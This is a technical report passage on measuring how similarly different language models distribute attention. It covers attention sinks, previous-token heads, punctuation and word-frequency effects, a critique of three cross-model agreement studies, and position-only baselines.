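Some recent designs reduce the sink deliberately. In gated attention, the model multiplies a head's output by learned numbers that depend on the input, so it can switch a head off without a sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in a 15-billion-parameter model that gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer. Separate gates for each head cut the average to 4.8%, but a gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1%. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in their own tiny models. A model with gated attention may therefore still have a sink.

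OpenAI's gpt-oss models instead add a learned score for each head to the denominator of the softmax. This works like an extra token that never appears in the map. The weights on the real tokens sum to less than one, so we need to rescale each row before comparing it with a row from another model. The extra term may not remove the ordinary sink entirely. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, tracked attention to the first token in gpt-oss and increased it by editing the vectors that pass between layers.

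Other models have fewer attention maps to compare. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 93 layers. Rizwan and colleagues write that 69 of them replace softmax attention with a running summary of fixed size, which leaves 24 with ordinary maps.

The layer where sinks first appear can vary from prompt to prompt, even within one model. Yang and Song defined the start of a sink as the first layer in which at least half of the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. In one set of 50 prompts, Qwen3 reached this point at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. So a comparison of the fifth layers of two models could include the sink for some prompts and miss it for others.

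Diffusion language models differ the most. They start from a text made up of placeholders and fill it in over many steps, and every token can attend to every other. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied three of them:

- In LLaDA-8B, sinks form on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-text tokens, and tend to move to the right as the text fills in.
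- In Dream-7B, which started from the weights of a causal model, they often begin at the rightmost placeholder and move left.
- In MMaDA-8B, they are rarer and mostly stay where they are.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that diffusion models typically use the placeholders as sinks. The two accounts are compatible, at least for LLaDA, where Rulli and colleagues found that in some of the deepest layers the placeholders attend to one sink and the finished tokens to another. Removing the first column from a diffusion model's map would often miss the sink, and the result would also depend on the step at which we took the map.

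### Previous-token and local attention

To find previous-token heads, researchers average how much attention each head gives to the token just before the current one, across many texts. Some use random tokens, which have no grammar that could draw attention to the previous word. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores heads on a string of 100 random tokens that appears twice in a row. The highest-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers. Scores fall gradually from one head to the next, so the number of previous-token heads depends on the cutoff.

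Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counts a head as a previous-token head if it gives the previous token at least 30 times as much attention as the average other token, and if this ratio is higher than the head's ratios for five other patterns. In Xu's 256-token sequences, a ratio of 30 means that only about 11% of the head's attention goes to the previous token, so the label covers many heads that send most of their attention elsewhere.

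Xu applied this test to the heads whose outputs varied most with the text over the course of training.

| | GPT-2-style model, 124M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads in the model | 144 | 144 | 384 |
| heads in the ranking | 30 | 30 | 80 |
| previous-token heads | 9 | 9 | 25 |
| heads that attend to the current token | 14 | 11 | 18 |
| first-token heads | 0 | 6 | 20 |

Previous-token heads make up about 6% of all heads in each model, and the true share could be higher because Xu classified only the top-ranked heads. The ranking greatly understates the share of first-token heads, whose output varies little. Xu classes 20% of all heads in the GPT-2-style model and at least 70% in Pythia-410M as first-token heads. The 20% share was stable over further training and stayed the same after the model's training data changed from one collection of English web text to another.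 We would expect this of a default, though the two collections are similar.

Each of the three models also has one nearly perfect previous-token head. The ratios for these heads are 27,776, 81,792 and 23,634, so each gives roughly 99% of its attention to the previous token. They are in the seventh of 12 layers, the fourth of 12 and the sixth of 24. Matching heads across models would pair them with a cosine close to 1, but comparing heads at the same depth could miss the resemblance.

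Counting heads may be misleading, because several heads can share one mechanism. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into small components. One head gives most of its attention to the previous token, and many others give it a substantial share. Removing a single component of the queries destroyed the attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. This suggests that previous-token and local-window attention partly come from the same mechanism. In Xu's study, no top-ranked head in the two smaller models had attention to the tokens two to five places back as its strongest pattern, so local-window attention may be mostly a blurred form of previous-token attention.

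Models usually learn how quickly attention falls with distance, but some designs fix part of it in advance. ALiBi (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2022) subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. In a layer with eight heads, the penalty per token runs from 1/2 in the first head to 1/256 in the last. If the scores are otherwise equal, each step back in the first head multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, so the current token and the four before it receive 92% of the attention. In the last head, the weight halves only every 177 tokens. Two models with eight ALiBi heads per layer therefore start training with the same eight decay curves.

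Previous-token attention depends somewhat on which tokens are involved, as well as on position, because early layers have to join the pieces of split words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses the weights alone to calculate how strongly pairs of tokens attract each other. Some first-layer heads assign high scores to pairs that form a word, such as "sap" and "iens".

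The same attention pattern can also have very different effects. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies an early layer's attention to the preceding token, both within split words and between whole words. The researchers took pairs such as "po|or" and "err|or", which share their second piece, and copied the attention layer's output at that piece from one word's run into the other's. This moved the model's late representation 51% of the way toward the word the output came from. For pairs of whole words such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same swap moved it only 6% of the way. Treating all attention to the preceding token as a default would therefore also discard some attention that helps the model recognize words.

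### Punctuation and separators

Evidence on punctuation began with BERT, in which Clark and colleagues found heads that attend to periods and commas. They also described heads that seem to do little when the pattern they respond to is absent. Barbero and colleagues count this "no-op" behavior as an early observation of the attention sink. In BERT, such attention goes mostly to a special separator token, which every token can attend to because BERT has no causal mask.

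Causal models also have punctuation sinks, although the first token is usually the strongest sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the extreme activations typical of sinks occur in Llama-2-7B both at the first token and at the first period or line break. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their explanation extends to sinks in the middle of a text. The causal mask forces the first token to attend only to itself, but a later period can also attend to the tokens before it.

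The algebra of the GPT-2 circuit suggests how a model could favor any kind of token. If $b$ is the query bias, token *i*'s score for token *j* contains

$$(q_i + b)\cdot k_j = q_i \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j.$$

The last term depends only on the attended token. If the keys of commas have a large dot product with $b$, every later token will attend more to commas, regardless of its own content. In a model without a query bias, a component shared by all queries would have the same effect. This is an inference from the formula, and Ran-Milo and colleagues tested it only for the first position.

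Some attention to punctuation is a response to a particular sequence of tokens rather than a default. For example, Gemma's apostrophe head attends to an apostrophe only from the next token, whereas a default would draw attention from all later tokens.

It is hard to measure how much attention separators attract by themselves in ordinary text, because periods also mark the ends of sentences, where attention is useful for other reasons. *SepSeq* (2026) avoids this problem by testing Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on sequences of 20 random digits, one version with only spaces between the digits and another with a line break after every eight tokens. Random digits contain no sentences to summarize, so extra attention to the line breaks would be almost entirely due to their being separators. The same design would work for comparing models if each tokenizer represents the line break as a separate token.

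### Rare and common words

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found heads in translation models that attend to the rarest words in a sentence. Those heads were in the encoder, which reads the source sentence without a causal mask, so they don't show that today's causal models do the same.

Later work on causal models found no special route for rare words. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) examines neurons that respond to rare tokens and tests whether particular heads supply them with information. Removing a single head chosen for its influence changed these neurons' activity only slightly, and about as much as removing one chosen at random. A comparison of the attention distributions of rare and common tokens also found no evidence of selective routing.

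This result doesn't rule out that attention varies with word frequency by default. A model could give rare words slightly more attention in hundreds of heads without depending on any one head. This would still raise the rank correlations between per-token profiles.

Frequency can also affect attention indirectly, through heads that respond to content. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it before, copy rare tokens less reliably, even though their task is the same for all tokens.

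Rare words tend to be longer than common ones, are more often nouns and names, and carry more information about the topic, so any measurement of a frequency effect has to account for these differences. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) controls for some of them by pairing each token that appears fewer than 100 times in a large collection of web text with one that appears more than 10,000 times. The paired tokens have the same part of speech, a similar position in the sentence and nearly the same number of characters. They still differ in meaning, so a preference for rare words could partly be a preference for informative ones. Whether such word properties predict shared attention is a separate question that requires comparing several models.

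### Why a large weight can mean a small contribution

An attention weight is only half of what a token contributes. The other half is its value vector $v_j$, as transformed by the output matrix $W_O$. The size of token *j*'s contribution to token *i* is therefore

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O \rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the value vector is short, even a large weight adds little.

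Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring attention by the size of the value vectors as well as the weights in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*. They found that frequent tokens which receive a lot of attention can have small value vectors, so they contribute much less than their weights alone would indicate. This may be because a head has to put its attention somewhere even when it can't use it, and putting it on a common token with a small value vector barely changes the output.

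Sink tokens also contribute less than their attention weights suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 ordinary ones in each of two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The average length of the value vectors was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. With the LLaDA lengths, a sink that receives 60% of the attention would supply only 32% of the total contribution, because 0.6 × 2.36 is 1.42 and 0.4 × 7.60 is 3.04. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the effect of the output matrix.

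Weighting by value length can considerably reduce a sink's effect on a similarity score, but doesn't remove it. The earlier pair of rows, which share only a sink with 0.6 of the attention, have a cosine of 0.96. If we multiply every weight by the LLaDA lengths, the sink's entry becomes 1.42 and the other ten become 0.30 each, and the cosine falls to 0.68. It would fall further with a smaller value vector at the sink, but would reach zero only if the sink contributed nothing.

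A sink hardly changes rank correlations between per-token profiles, which may explain why such weights had so little effect on the agreement that Maiorca and colleagues measured.

Value-weighting brings attention closer to what influences a model's predictions. Maiorca and colleagues estimated how much a small change to each input token would alter Qwen2.5-0.5B's outputs on 85 documents. After they removed the effect of position, the rank correlation between this influence and the attention profile was 0.53 with plain weights and 0.64 with value-weighted ones. Both versions of attention remain imperfect guides to influence, partly because a token can also affect the output indirectly, through other tokens over several layers.

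Adding up lengths could also exaggerate the total, since two heads may write in opposite directions and cancel out. This seems to be a minor problem, because in four trained models the heads' combined output was at most 17% smaller than it would have been if they had written in unrelated directions. A more serious limitation is that a short vector can still matter, because later layers can amplify it. The removal experiments in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* test importance more directly. In the deeper layers, heads with stronger sinks mattered less, which fits the view that they write very little.

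## Studies that report agreement between models

Three studies measure how closely attention agrees across language models. Zhao and colleagues compare the maps of single heads and keep all the defaults. Liang and colleagues compare one averaged map per model and remove most sinks. Maiorca and colleagues compare per-token profiles and remove sinks and position. All three report high agreement, but different defaults remain in their scores. Calculations below that cite no source are this report's own.

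### Matching single heads

Zhao and colleagues compared each head in Qwen2-72B with its best match among the 784 heads in Qwen2-7B (28 layers of 28 heads) and report an average cosine of 0.954 on Wikipedia text. They averaged the similarity scores rather than the maps, so this figure is not affected by the tendency of maps averaged over many heads to look alike.

The procedure doesn't remove the first token, so every sink counts in full. It also leaves in the effects of previous-token attention, local windows, punctuation and word frequency. Keeping the best of 784 matches raises the score further.

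A shared sink alone could produce the cosine of 0.954. If two heads have nothing else in common and each spreads its remaining attention evenly over ten tokens, the sink needs 59% of each head's attention to reach that value. With 40 tokens each, it needs 42%. Sinks of this size are common in large models, and the search for the best match tends to pair each head with one whose sink is about as strong.

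Zhao and colleagues also found that the most similar maps aren't the safest to swap. They replaced the attention maps in Qwen2-72B with matched maps from a smaller model, eight layers at a time, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Replacing layers near the end left accuracy at about 0.82, close to the original model's. Replacing the first eight layers cut it to 0.57, and replacing the next eight cut it to 0.54. The first half of the model, apart from the first two layers, had the highest average similarity. The researchers suspect that early errors build up through the later layers. Another possibility is that cosine similarity mostly reflects sinks, while the early layers depend on a small part of the map that has little effect on the cosine.

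### Why the score drops between model series

When Zhao and colleagues paired Qwen2-72B with Llama-3.2-1B instead, the average fell to 0.568. Having fewer heads to choose from can't explain much of this drop. The Llama model has 512 heads, and the expected highest of 512 scores is only about 0.1 standard deviations below the expected highest of 784.

The way they aligned the tokens may explain more. The two series have different tokenizers, so the researchers kept the longest sequence of tokens common to both versions of the text. Llama's tokenizer normally adds a start-of-text marker, which receives most of the sink attention, and Qwen2's doesn't. If the Llama model ran with its marker, the alignment would have deleted it for lack of a match in Qwen2's version. That would have removed Llama's sink but kept Qwen2's, which falls on the first word.

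The effect could be large. For example, in one row Qwen might give 0.6 to the first word and 0.04 to each of ten others, while Llama gives 0.6 to its marker and 0.04 to each of the same ten words. The weights on those ten words are identical, but once the marker is removed, the cosine between the two rows is only 0.21. Searching for the best match would reduce the effect, because some Llama heads may also attend to the first word. Still, the drop from 0.954 to 0.568 may partly reflect where the two series put their sinks.

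*SmallKV*, a follow-up with the same first author, supports this reading to some extent. Its authors dropped the first few tokens before computing similarity, because sinks would otherwise have pushed some scores to about 0.99. These are some of their results:

| small model | large model | text | similarity without the first few tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.81 |
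| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | BBH | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen2-7B | MMLU | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | BBH | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-7B | BBH | 0.56 |

The score for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B is well below 0.954, while the score between series is almost the same as before. We would expect this if the sink had raised the score within the series but not between series. The comparison is loose, though, because the texts and the large model in the last row differ.

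The statistic also seems to differ. Where *SmallKV* describes its measure in detail, it is the cosine between column totals (the total attention each token receives from a head) rather than between whole maps. Random maps score much higher on column totals than on whole maps. For two random maps of 100 tokens, the cosine between column totals is about 0.98, and dropping the first four columns hardly changes it. Each total adds up many rows, which evens out the differences between tokens and leaves both sets of totals declining smoothly from left to right. Trained heads are less even than random ones, so they can score lower, as the 0.56 shows. But a score of 0.81 or even 0.98 could still come largely from position.

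Similarity also depends on the text. The same two Qwen2 models score 0.85 on BBH and 0.98 on MMLU. This gap is as wide as some of those between different pairs of models, so a single average for "similarity within a series" hides much of the variation. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and their fixed layout of letters and line breaks may attract attention in the same way in both models.

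### Splitting attention into orders

Liang and colleagues avoid matching heads altogether. They start from attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020 to trace how information moves through all the layers of a model. A token's vector can pass through a layer in two ways. The attention heads mix it with other tokens' vectors, and a residual connection carries it past the heads unchanged. If $A^{(i)}$ is the average map of the heads in layer *i* and $I$ is the identity matrix (each token attends only to itself), the layer's combined effect is $A^{(i)} + I$. Rollout multiplies these together over all *N* layers:

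$$\hat{A} = (A^{(N)}+I)\cdots(A^{(2)}+I)(A^{(1)}+I).$$

With two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(A^{(2)}+I)(A^{(1)}+I) = I + \left(A^{(1)}+A^{(2)}\right) + A^{(2)}A^{(1)}.$$

The term $I$ represents information that bypasses both attention layers, while $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ represent information that passes through only one of them. The product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$ represents information that passes through both, moving from token *j* to an intermediate token *m* in the first layer and from *m* to token *i* in the second. Its entry for *i* and *j* sums over all choices of *m*.

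With *N* layers there are $2^N$ routes, because each layer offers two choices. The number of attention layers on a route is its order. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ routes of order *k*, and averaging them gives the order-*k* map:

$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = \binom{N}{k}^{-1}\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_k} A^{(i_k)}\cdots A^{(i_1)}, \qquad \hat{A} = \sum_{k=0}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\hat{A}^{(k)}.$$

The first-order map is the average over all layers. Every order-*k* map is a valid attention map, because the product of lower-triangular tables whose rows sum to one is also lower triangular with rows that sum to one.

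Splitting rollout in this way is useful because the full version is nearly the same for every text. Liang and colleagues found that it concentrates on a few unimportant tokens, while low-order maps do so less. They suggest that models need fewer mixing steps than they have layers, so long routes carry little information. Simple arithmetic would produce the same pattern. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so attention that reaches it never leaves. If every later token gives a share *s* to the first token in each layer, the order-*k* map gives it

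$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

For *s* = 0.5, this is 0.5 at first order, 0.75 at second order and 0.875 at third order. By order 14 it is above 0.9999.

Rollout consists almost entirely of such high orders. In a 28-layer model such as Qwen2-1.5B or Llama-3.2-3B, orders 10 to 18 supply 91% of rollout's total weight, and the first three orders supply about 0.001%. Comparing two models' full rollouts would therefore mostly compare how their sinks accumulate over many layers.

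The method treats all heads in a layer alike and gives the residual connection the same weight as attention. It also leaves out the value vectors, so attention to a sink counts in full even if the sink contributes little to the output.

### What the three-standard-deviation rule removes

Even a first-order map can have a strong sink. Before comparing maps, Liang and colleagues set to zero every weight more than three standard deviations above its row's mean, then rescale each row to sum to one. They do this because a few extreme values would obscure the rest of the map in the image-based methods they use to compare models.

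The rule catches most strong sinks, but the result depends on the other weights in the row. In a row of 50 weights, it removes up to four equal peaks if the other weights are close to zero. Five equal peaks raise the standard deviation so much that all five stay. If the calculation leaves out masked tokens, the rule can't remove anything from the first ten rows, because no value among ten or fewer can lie more than three standard deviations above their mean.

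A strong sink can also cause the rule to miss smaller peaks. Suppose a row of 50 gives 0.5 to the first token and 0.2 to the previous token, and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the other 48. The threshold is then 0.24. The rule deletes the sink but keeps the previous token, whose share doubles to 0.4 when the row is rescaled. So the cleaned maps can show more previous-token attention than the originals. The rule doesn't target punctuation or word frequency either. It removes such a token only if its weight is extreme, and it would also remove a word whose extreme weight was justified.

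### Finding the same sentence in another model's maps

Liang and colleagues ran their retrieval test on the cleaned maps of 1,000 sentences, each at most 50 words long, from CoNLL-2012, a collection of annotated text. The table gives Hits@1, the share of searches that ranked the right sentence first. Each range covers the results from both search directions.

| pair of models | first order | second order | third order |
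|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B | 83–84% | 74–75% | 57–58% |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B | 93–96% | 85–92% | 64–70% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B | 94–95% | 92–94% | 86–90% |

These models come from different companies and use different tokenizers, so the first-order results are impressive. Two models that shared only a first-token sink and previous-token attention would score little better than chance, except where resizing the maps revealed a sentence's length.

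Punctuation is a more serious alternative explanation. Three commas can be placed among 50 words in 19,600 ways. If three commas fell at random in each of the 1,000 sentences, about 95% of the sentences would have a unique arrangement. Two models that agreed only in giving extra attention to commas could in principle retrieve most sentences correctly. Real commas are less random and the maps are noisy, so the models would probably do worse in practice. But the test doesn't rule this out, and the same applies to rare words.

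Retrieval was less reliable for BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, older models that fill in missing words and can attend in both directions. First-order results ranged from 52% to 92% and depended on which model's maps were used to search. Searching with BERT's maps returned the right RoBERTa map 76% of the time, but searching with RoBERTa's maps returned the right BERT map only 52% of the time. The similarity between two maps is the same whichever one is used to search, so the difference must come from the competing candidates. The right map is harder to pick out if a model's maps all resemble one another. Retrieval accuracy therefore measures how distinct each model's maps are, as well as how well the two models agree.

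In a second test, Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to recognize sentences from their attention maps. They trained it on four maps of each of the 1,000 sentences, one from each of four models, and it learned to output the sentence's number. They then tested it on maps of the same sentences from a model in a different series. For example, they trained it on maps from two Llama and two Gemma models and tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B.

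First-order accuracy exceeded 90% in several of these tests. In a repeat using movie reviews, it was about 80% for the two Qwen2 models, 84% for the two Gemma models, and 96% and 97% for the two Llama models. With 2,000 sentences instead of 1,000, it ranged from 64% to 94%. Each figure is the best of three training runs with different settings, which probably inflates it a little.

The classifier can learn to ignore whatever is the same in all sentences and use what differs, so it is less sensitive than cosine similarity to any sinks that remain after the cleaning. For the same reason, high accuracy shows only that the maps share enough detail to identify a sentence, not that they are similar overall. Such details can include the positions of commas and rare words. In a separate check, the agreement disappeared when the researchers randomized the models' weights.

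### Comparing per-token profiles across 67 models

Maiorca and colleagues cover far more models: 67 open models from 38 families, with between 0.27 and 117 billion parameters. They use 850 documents, 50 from each of 17 parts of the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific abstracts, books and chat logs. Each model reads at most 2,048 tokens of each document.

To compare two models on a document, the researchers start from the value-weighted per-token profile. With $c^{(h)}_{ij}$ for token *j*'s contribution to token *i* through head *h*, it is

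$$p_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_h\sum_{i\ge j} c^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where *Z* makes the profile sum to one. They copy this profile onto the characters, which avoids the bias that comes from adding up the pieces of split words. They then convert it to ranks and subtract the average rank within each of 50 stretches. About 4,800 characters are typically available for scoring, so a stretch covers about 96 characters, or some 16 words. Correlating what is left gives a Spearman score, which they average over the documents.

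This design removes more defaults than either of the others. Previous-token and local-window attention barely affect the profile, ranking limits the sink's effect to a few characters out of thousands, and the subtraction removes gradual effects of position.

This leaves anything that varies from word to word within a stretch of 16 words. That includes responses to meaning, but also preferences for punctuation, capital letters, sentence openings and rare words.

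Maiorca and colleagues excluded punctuation from the score but kept it in the models' input. Agreement with the consensus of the other models rose only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.871, and to 0.873 when they also excluded spaces. When they scored only punctuation marks, agreement was 0.865. A general tendency to attend equally to all punctuation would produce no agreement there, because it wouldn't distinguish one mark from another. A tendency to attend more to periods than to commas could explain some of the agreement.

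Word frequency is harder to rule out. If models shared a preference for the rarer half of the words, the scoring method would remove none of its effect, and that preference alone could produce a correlation of about 0.75, though real preferences are surely weaker than that.

### One model against the consensus

The headline figure, 0.867, is the average agreement between one model and the mean profile of the other 66. Between two individual models, it is 0.761. The difference comes from averaging, which cancels out the quirks of individual models. If every pair of profiles correlates at *r*, one profile correlates with the mean of *k* others at

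$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r + (1-r)/k}}.$$

Maiorca and colleagues measured agreement with consensuses of different sizes, and the formula with *r* = 0.761 comes close to all of their results.

| models in the consensus | measured agreement | agreement from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| 5 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| 10 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| 20 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| 66 | 0.867 | 0.870 |

0.867 and 0.761 describe the same result, so the higher number isn't additional evidence. Even with an unlimited number of models, it would only rise to 0.872, the square root of 0.761. The lower number is the better measure of whether two given models attend to the same words.

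Part of that agreement comes from closely related models, so Maiorca and colleagues also sorted selected pairs by what the two models have in common.

| what the two models share | pairs | average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| one is the chat-tuned version of the other | 12 | 0.968 |
| one is a vision model built from the other | 3 | 0.941 |
| same family, different size | 22 | 0.889 |
| same architecture, different lab | 28 | 0.788 |
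| different lab, data and tokenizer | 85 | 0.755 |

The pairs in the last row have the least in common, but their agreement is almost as high as the average over all 2,211 pairs, so agreement between related models doesn't explain the overall result. Agreement varies widely within this group, with the middle 90% of pairs ranging from 0.547 to 0.868. Pairs that share an architecture score only 0.033 higher on average, which is less than the typical variation within either group.

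Related models affect the consensus figure more, since the consensus may include a chat-tuned or larger version of the model being compared. In a smaller comparison of 16 models, most of them from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, leaving a model's own family out of the consensus lowered agreement from 0.86 to 0.81. The effect should be weaker with 38 families, but it probably still raises the 0.867 figure slightly.

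The reported margin of error for 0.867 is ±0.003. It reflects the choice of documents, not the choice of models, so it doesn't measure how well the result would carry over to other models. On new text, a second collection of 8,292 documents, 12 of the models agreed with the consensus at 0.836 and with each other at 0.728.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

The figures 0.954, 96% and 0.867 are not evidence that single heads agree better than whole models, because they are on different scales, start from different baselines and include different defaults.

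| | Zhao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Maiorca and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| compared | best-matching single heads | one averaged map per model | per-token profiles |
| main result | 0.954 within a series, 0.568 between series | 83–96% of sentences found at first order | 0.761 between two models, 0.867 with the consensus |
| score without agreement | about 0.62 for one random pair at 100 tokens, more for the best match | 0.1% | about 0 |
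| defaults removed | none | most strong sinks | sinks, position, previous-token and local-window attention |
| defaults left in | all | previous-token and local-window attention, punctuation, word frequency | punctuation (tested separately), word frequency |

The same two models could get the highest similarity score in one study and the lowest in another. If two models shared a strong first-token sink and previous-token attention but responded to the text in unrelated ways, their best-matching heads would have a cosine close to 1, but their retrieval accuracy would be near chance and the Spearman correlation between their profiles would be about zero.

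A pair that shared only extra attention to commas could do well in retrieval but would have a low Spearman correlation.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the method stays the same. Zhao et al. and Maiorca et al. both find that models from the same family agree more than unrelated ones. The gap is 0.39 in the first study and 0.13 in the second, but we can't tell how much of that difference comes from the models and how much from a start marker that only one of the tokenizers adds.

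## Baselines from position and from altered text

One way to estimate how similar two models' attention maps would be from shared defaults alone is to average a model's maps over many texts, which leaves mostly the effects of position. Another is to alter the text or the map in a way that keeps some defaults and removes the rest of the pattern. These baselines keep different defaults, so they give different estimates of how much similarity remains after accounting for them.

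### Averaging maps over other texts

To estimate how much models A and B agree because of position, we can compare A's map of a text with a map from B that contains nothing about that text:

1. Run model B on many other texts and keep the first *n* tokens of each, where *n* is the length of the text in question. Cutting long texts is harmless, because the rows of a causal map don't depend on later tokens.
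2. For each head, average the weights cell by cell. Cell (*i*, *j*) then holds the attention that token *i* usually gives to token *j*, whatever the words are.
3. Score A's map of the text against B's average, using the same measure as for B's real map.

Suppose the last row of a five-token text's attention map is 0.50, 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 in model A and 0.55, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 in model B. Averaged over many texts, B's last row is 0.55, 0.08, 0.09, 0.20, 0.08. The third token in this text is a name, and B gives it more than twice the attention it usually gives that position. The cosine between A's row and B's row is 0.99, and the cosine between A's row and B's average is 0.98. Position alone produces almost the whole score, and the models' shared attention to the name adds less than 0.02.

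Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, show why the average is the natural choice. If $B$ is a head's map of a random text, $\bar{B}$ its average and $P$ any fixed map, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert B - P\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert B - \bar{B}\rVert^2 + \lVert P - \bar{B}\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right is the head's variance across texts, which doesn't depend on $P$. The error is therefore smallest when $P$ is the average, and the variance measures the part of the head's attention that no position-only map can reproduce.

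An average map is a flawed baseline because it lacks the variation of real maps. Suppose models A and B have the same average map, and the text-specific parts of their maps are equally large but unrelated. If the average accounts for a share *s* of each map's squared length, the two models' maps of the same text have a cosine of about *s*, but either map has a cosine of about $\sqrt{s}$ with the average. For *s* = 0.81, the real score would be 0.81 and the baseline 0.90, so subtracting the baseline would understate any remaining agreement. We can avoid this by scoring A's map against B's maps of other texts one at a time and then averaging the scores.

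Averaging by distance needs fewer texts because it pools all the cells whose two tokens are the same distance apart. A 50-token map has 1,275 permitted cells but only 50 distances, counting zero. Averaging this way captures previous-token and local-window attention but blurs the first-token sink, because the first token is at a different distance from each row. If every row after the first gives the sink a weight of 0.5, the sink adds only about 0.01 to the average at distance 1, but 0.5 at distance 49.

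Li and colleagues combine the two approaches. They give each position *j* a preference $\alpha_j$ and each distance a preference $\rho_{i-j}$, and compute

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(\alpha_k + \rho_{i-k})} \quad \text{for } j \le i.$$

For example, suppose the first position multiplies a token's weight by 10, distance 1 multiplies it by 4, and nothing else matters. Before rescaling, the fifth row is 10, 1, 1, 4, 1. Dividing by the sum, 17, gives 0.59 to the first token, 0.24 to the previous one and 0.06 to each of the others. This form has only two numbers per position, and fitting them requires only the total attention that each position receives and the total at each distance. In the heads that Li and colleagues replaced, using this form instead of the full average changed the model's final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

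The simplest position-only map is uniform attention, in which token *i* gives weight 1/*i* to itself and to every earlier token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces the maps of selected heads with uniform attention to test whether a model needs those maps to recover from corrupted text. As a baseline, uniform attention captures only the causal mask and flat attention, so it would miss a sink or a previous-token head.

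The average also depends on the choice of texts. If every text is a complete sentence, the first token is usually a capitalized word, and the average partly reflects sentence structure. With multiple-choice questions, it also reflects their layout. Maiorca and colleagues start each excerpt at a random point in its document, which avoids most of these effects. The texts should also match the compared text in whether they begin with a start marker, and in which marker they use.

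When the models have different tokenizers, it is best to average B's maps in B's own tokens and then convert the average to words, using B's tokenization of the text under comparison. Words split into several tokens then get the same inflated totals in the baseline as in the real map, so we don't mistake the inflation for a shared response to the text.

### Models with constant attention

Average maps can also show how much a model relies on attention that varies with the text. In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with 144 and 384 heads, with each head's average over a task's training texts. For each of six tasks, they froze the model's weights and trained a small classifier on its outputs. They moved the end-of-text separator to the same position in every input because averaging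 would otherwise spread the attention it receives over several positions.

Replacing every attention map with a constant one lowered scores by 8% on average. Replacing only half of them had little effect and sometimes improved scores. Models that scored higher with normal attention tended to lose more.

The 8% figure understates the importance of attention that varies with the text, because these classifiers do fairly well even if the model has no attention. The table shows the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model. The last column divides the gain from average maps by the gain from normal attention, both measured from the score without attention.

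| task | normal attention | average maps | no attention | share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| names of people, places and organizations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| sentiment of movie reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
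| whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

The shares are rough where the scores are close together, especially for paraphrases. Still, average maps keep nearly all of the gain when the model labels single words, which it can often do from the neighboring words. They keep much less when the model has to relate particular words in two sentences.

In about 90% of the average maps, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbors. About 40% of the maps put most of their weight on special markers, and some showed both patterns. When Hassid and colleagues used averages from one task's texts for the other tasks, scores changed by at most 0.01. A position-only baseline may therefore not be very sensitive to the choice of texts, as long as their format is the same.

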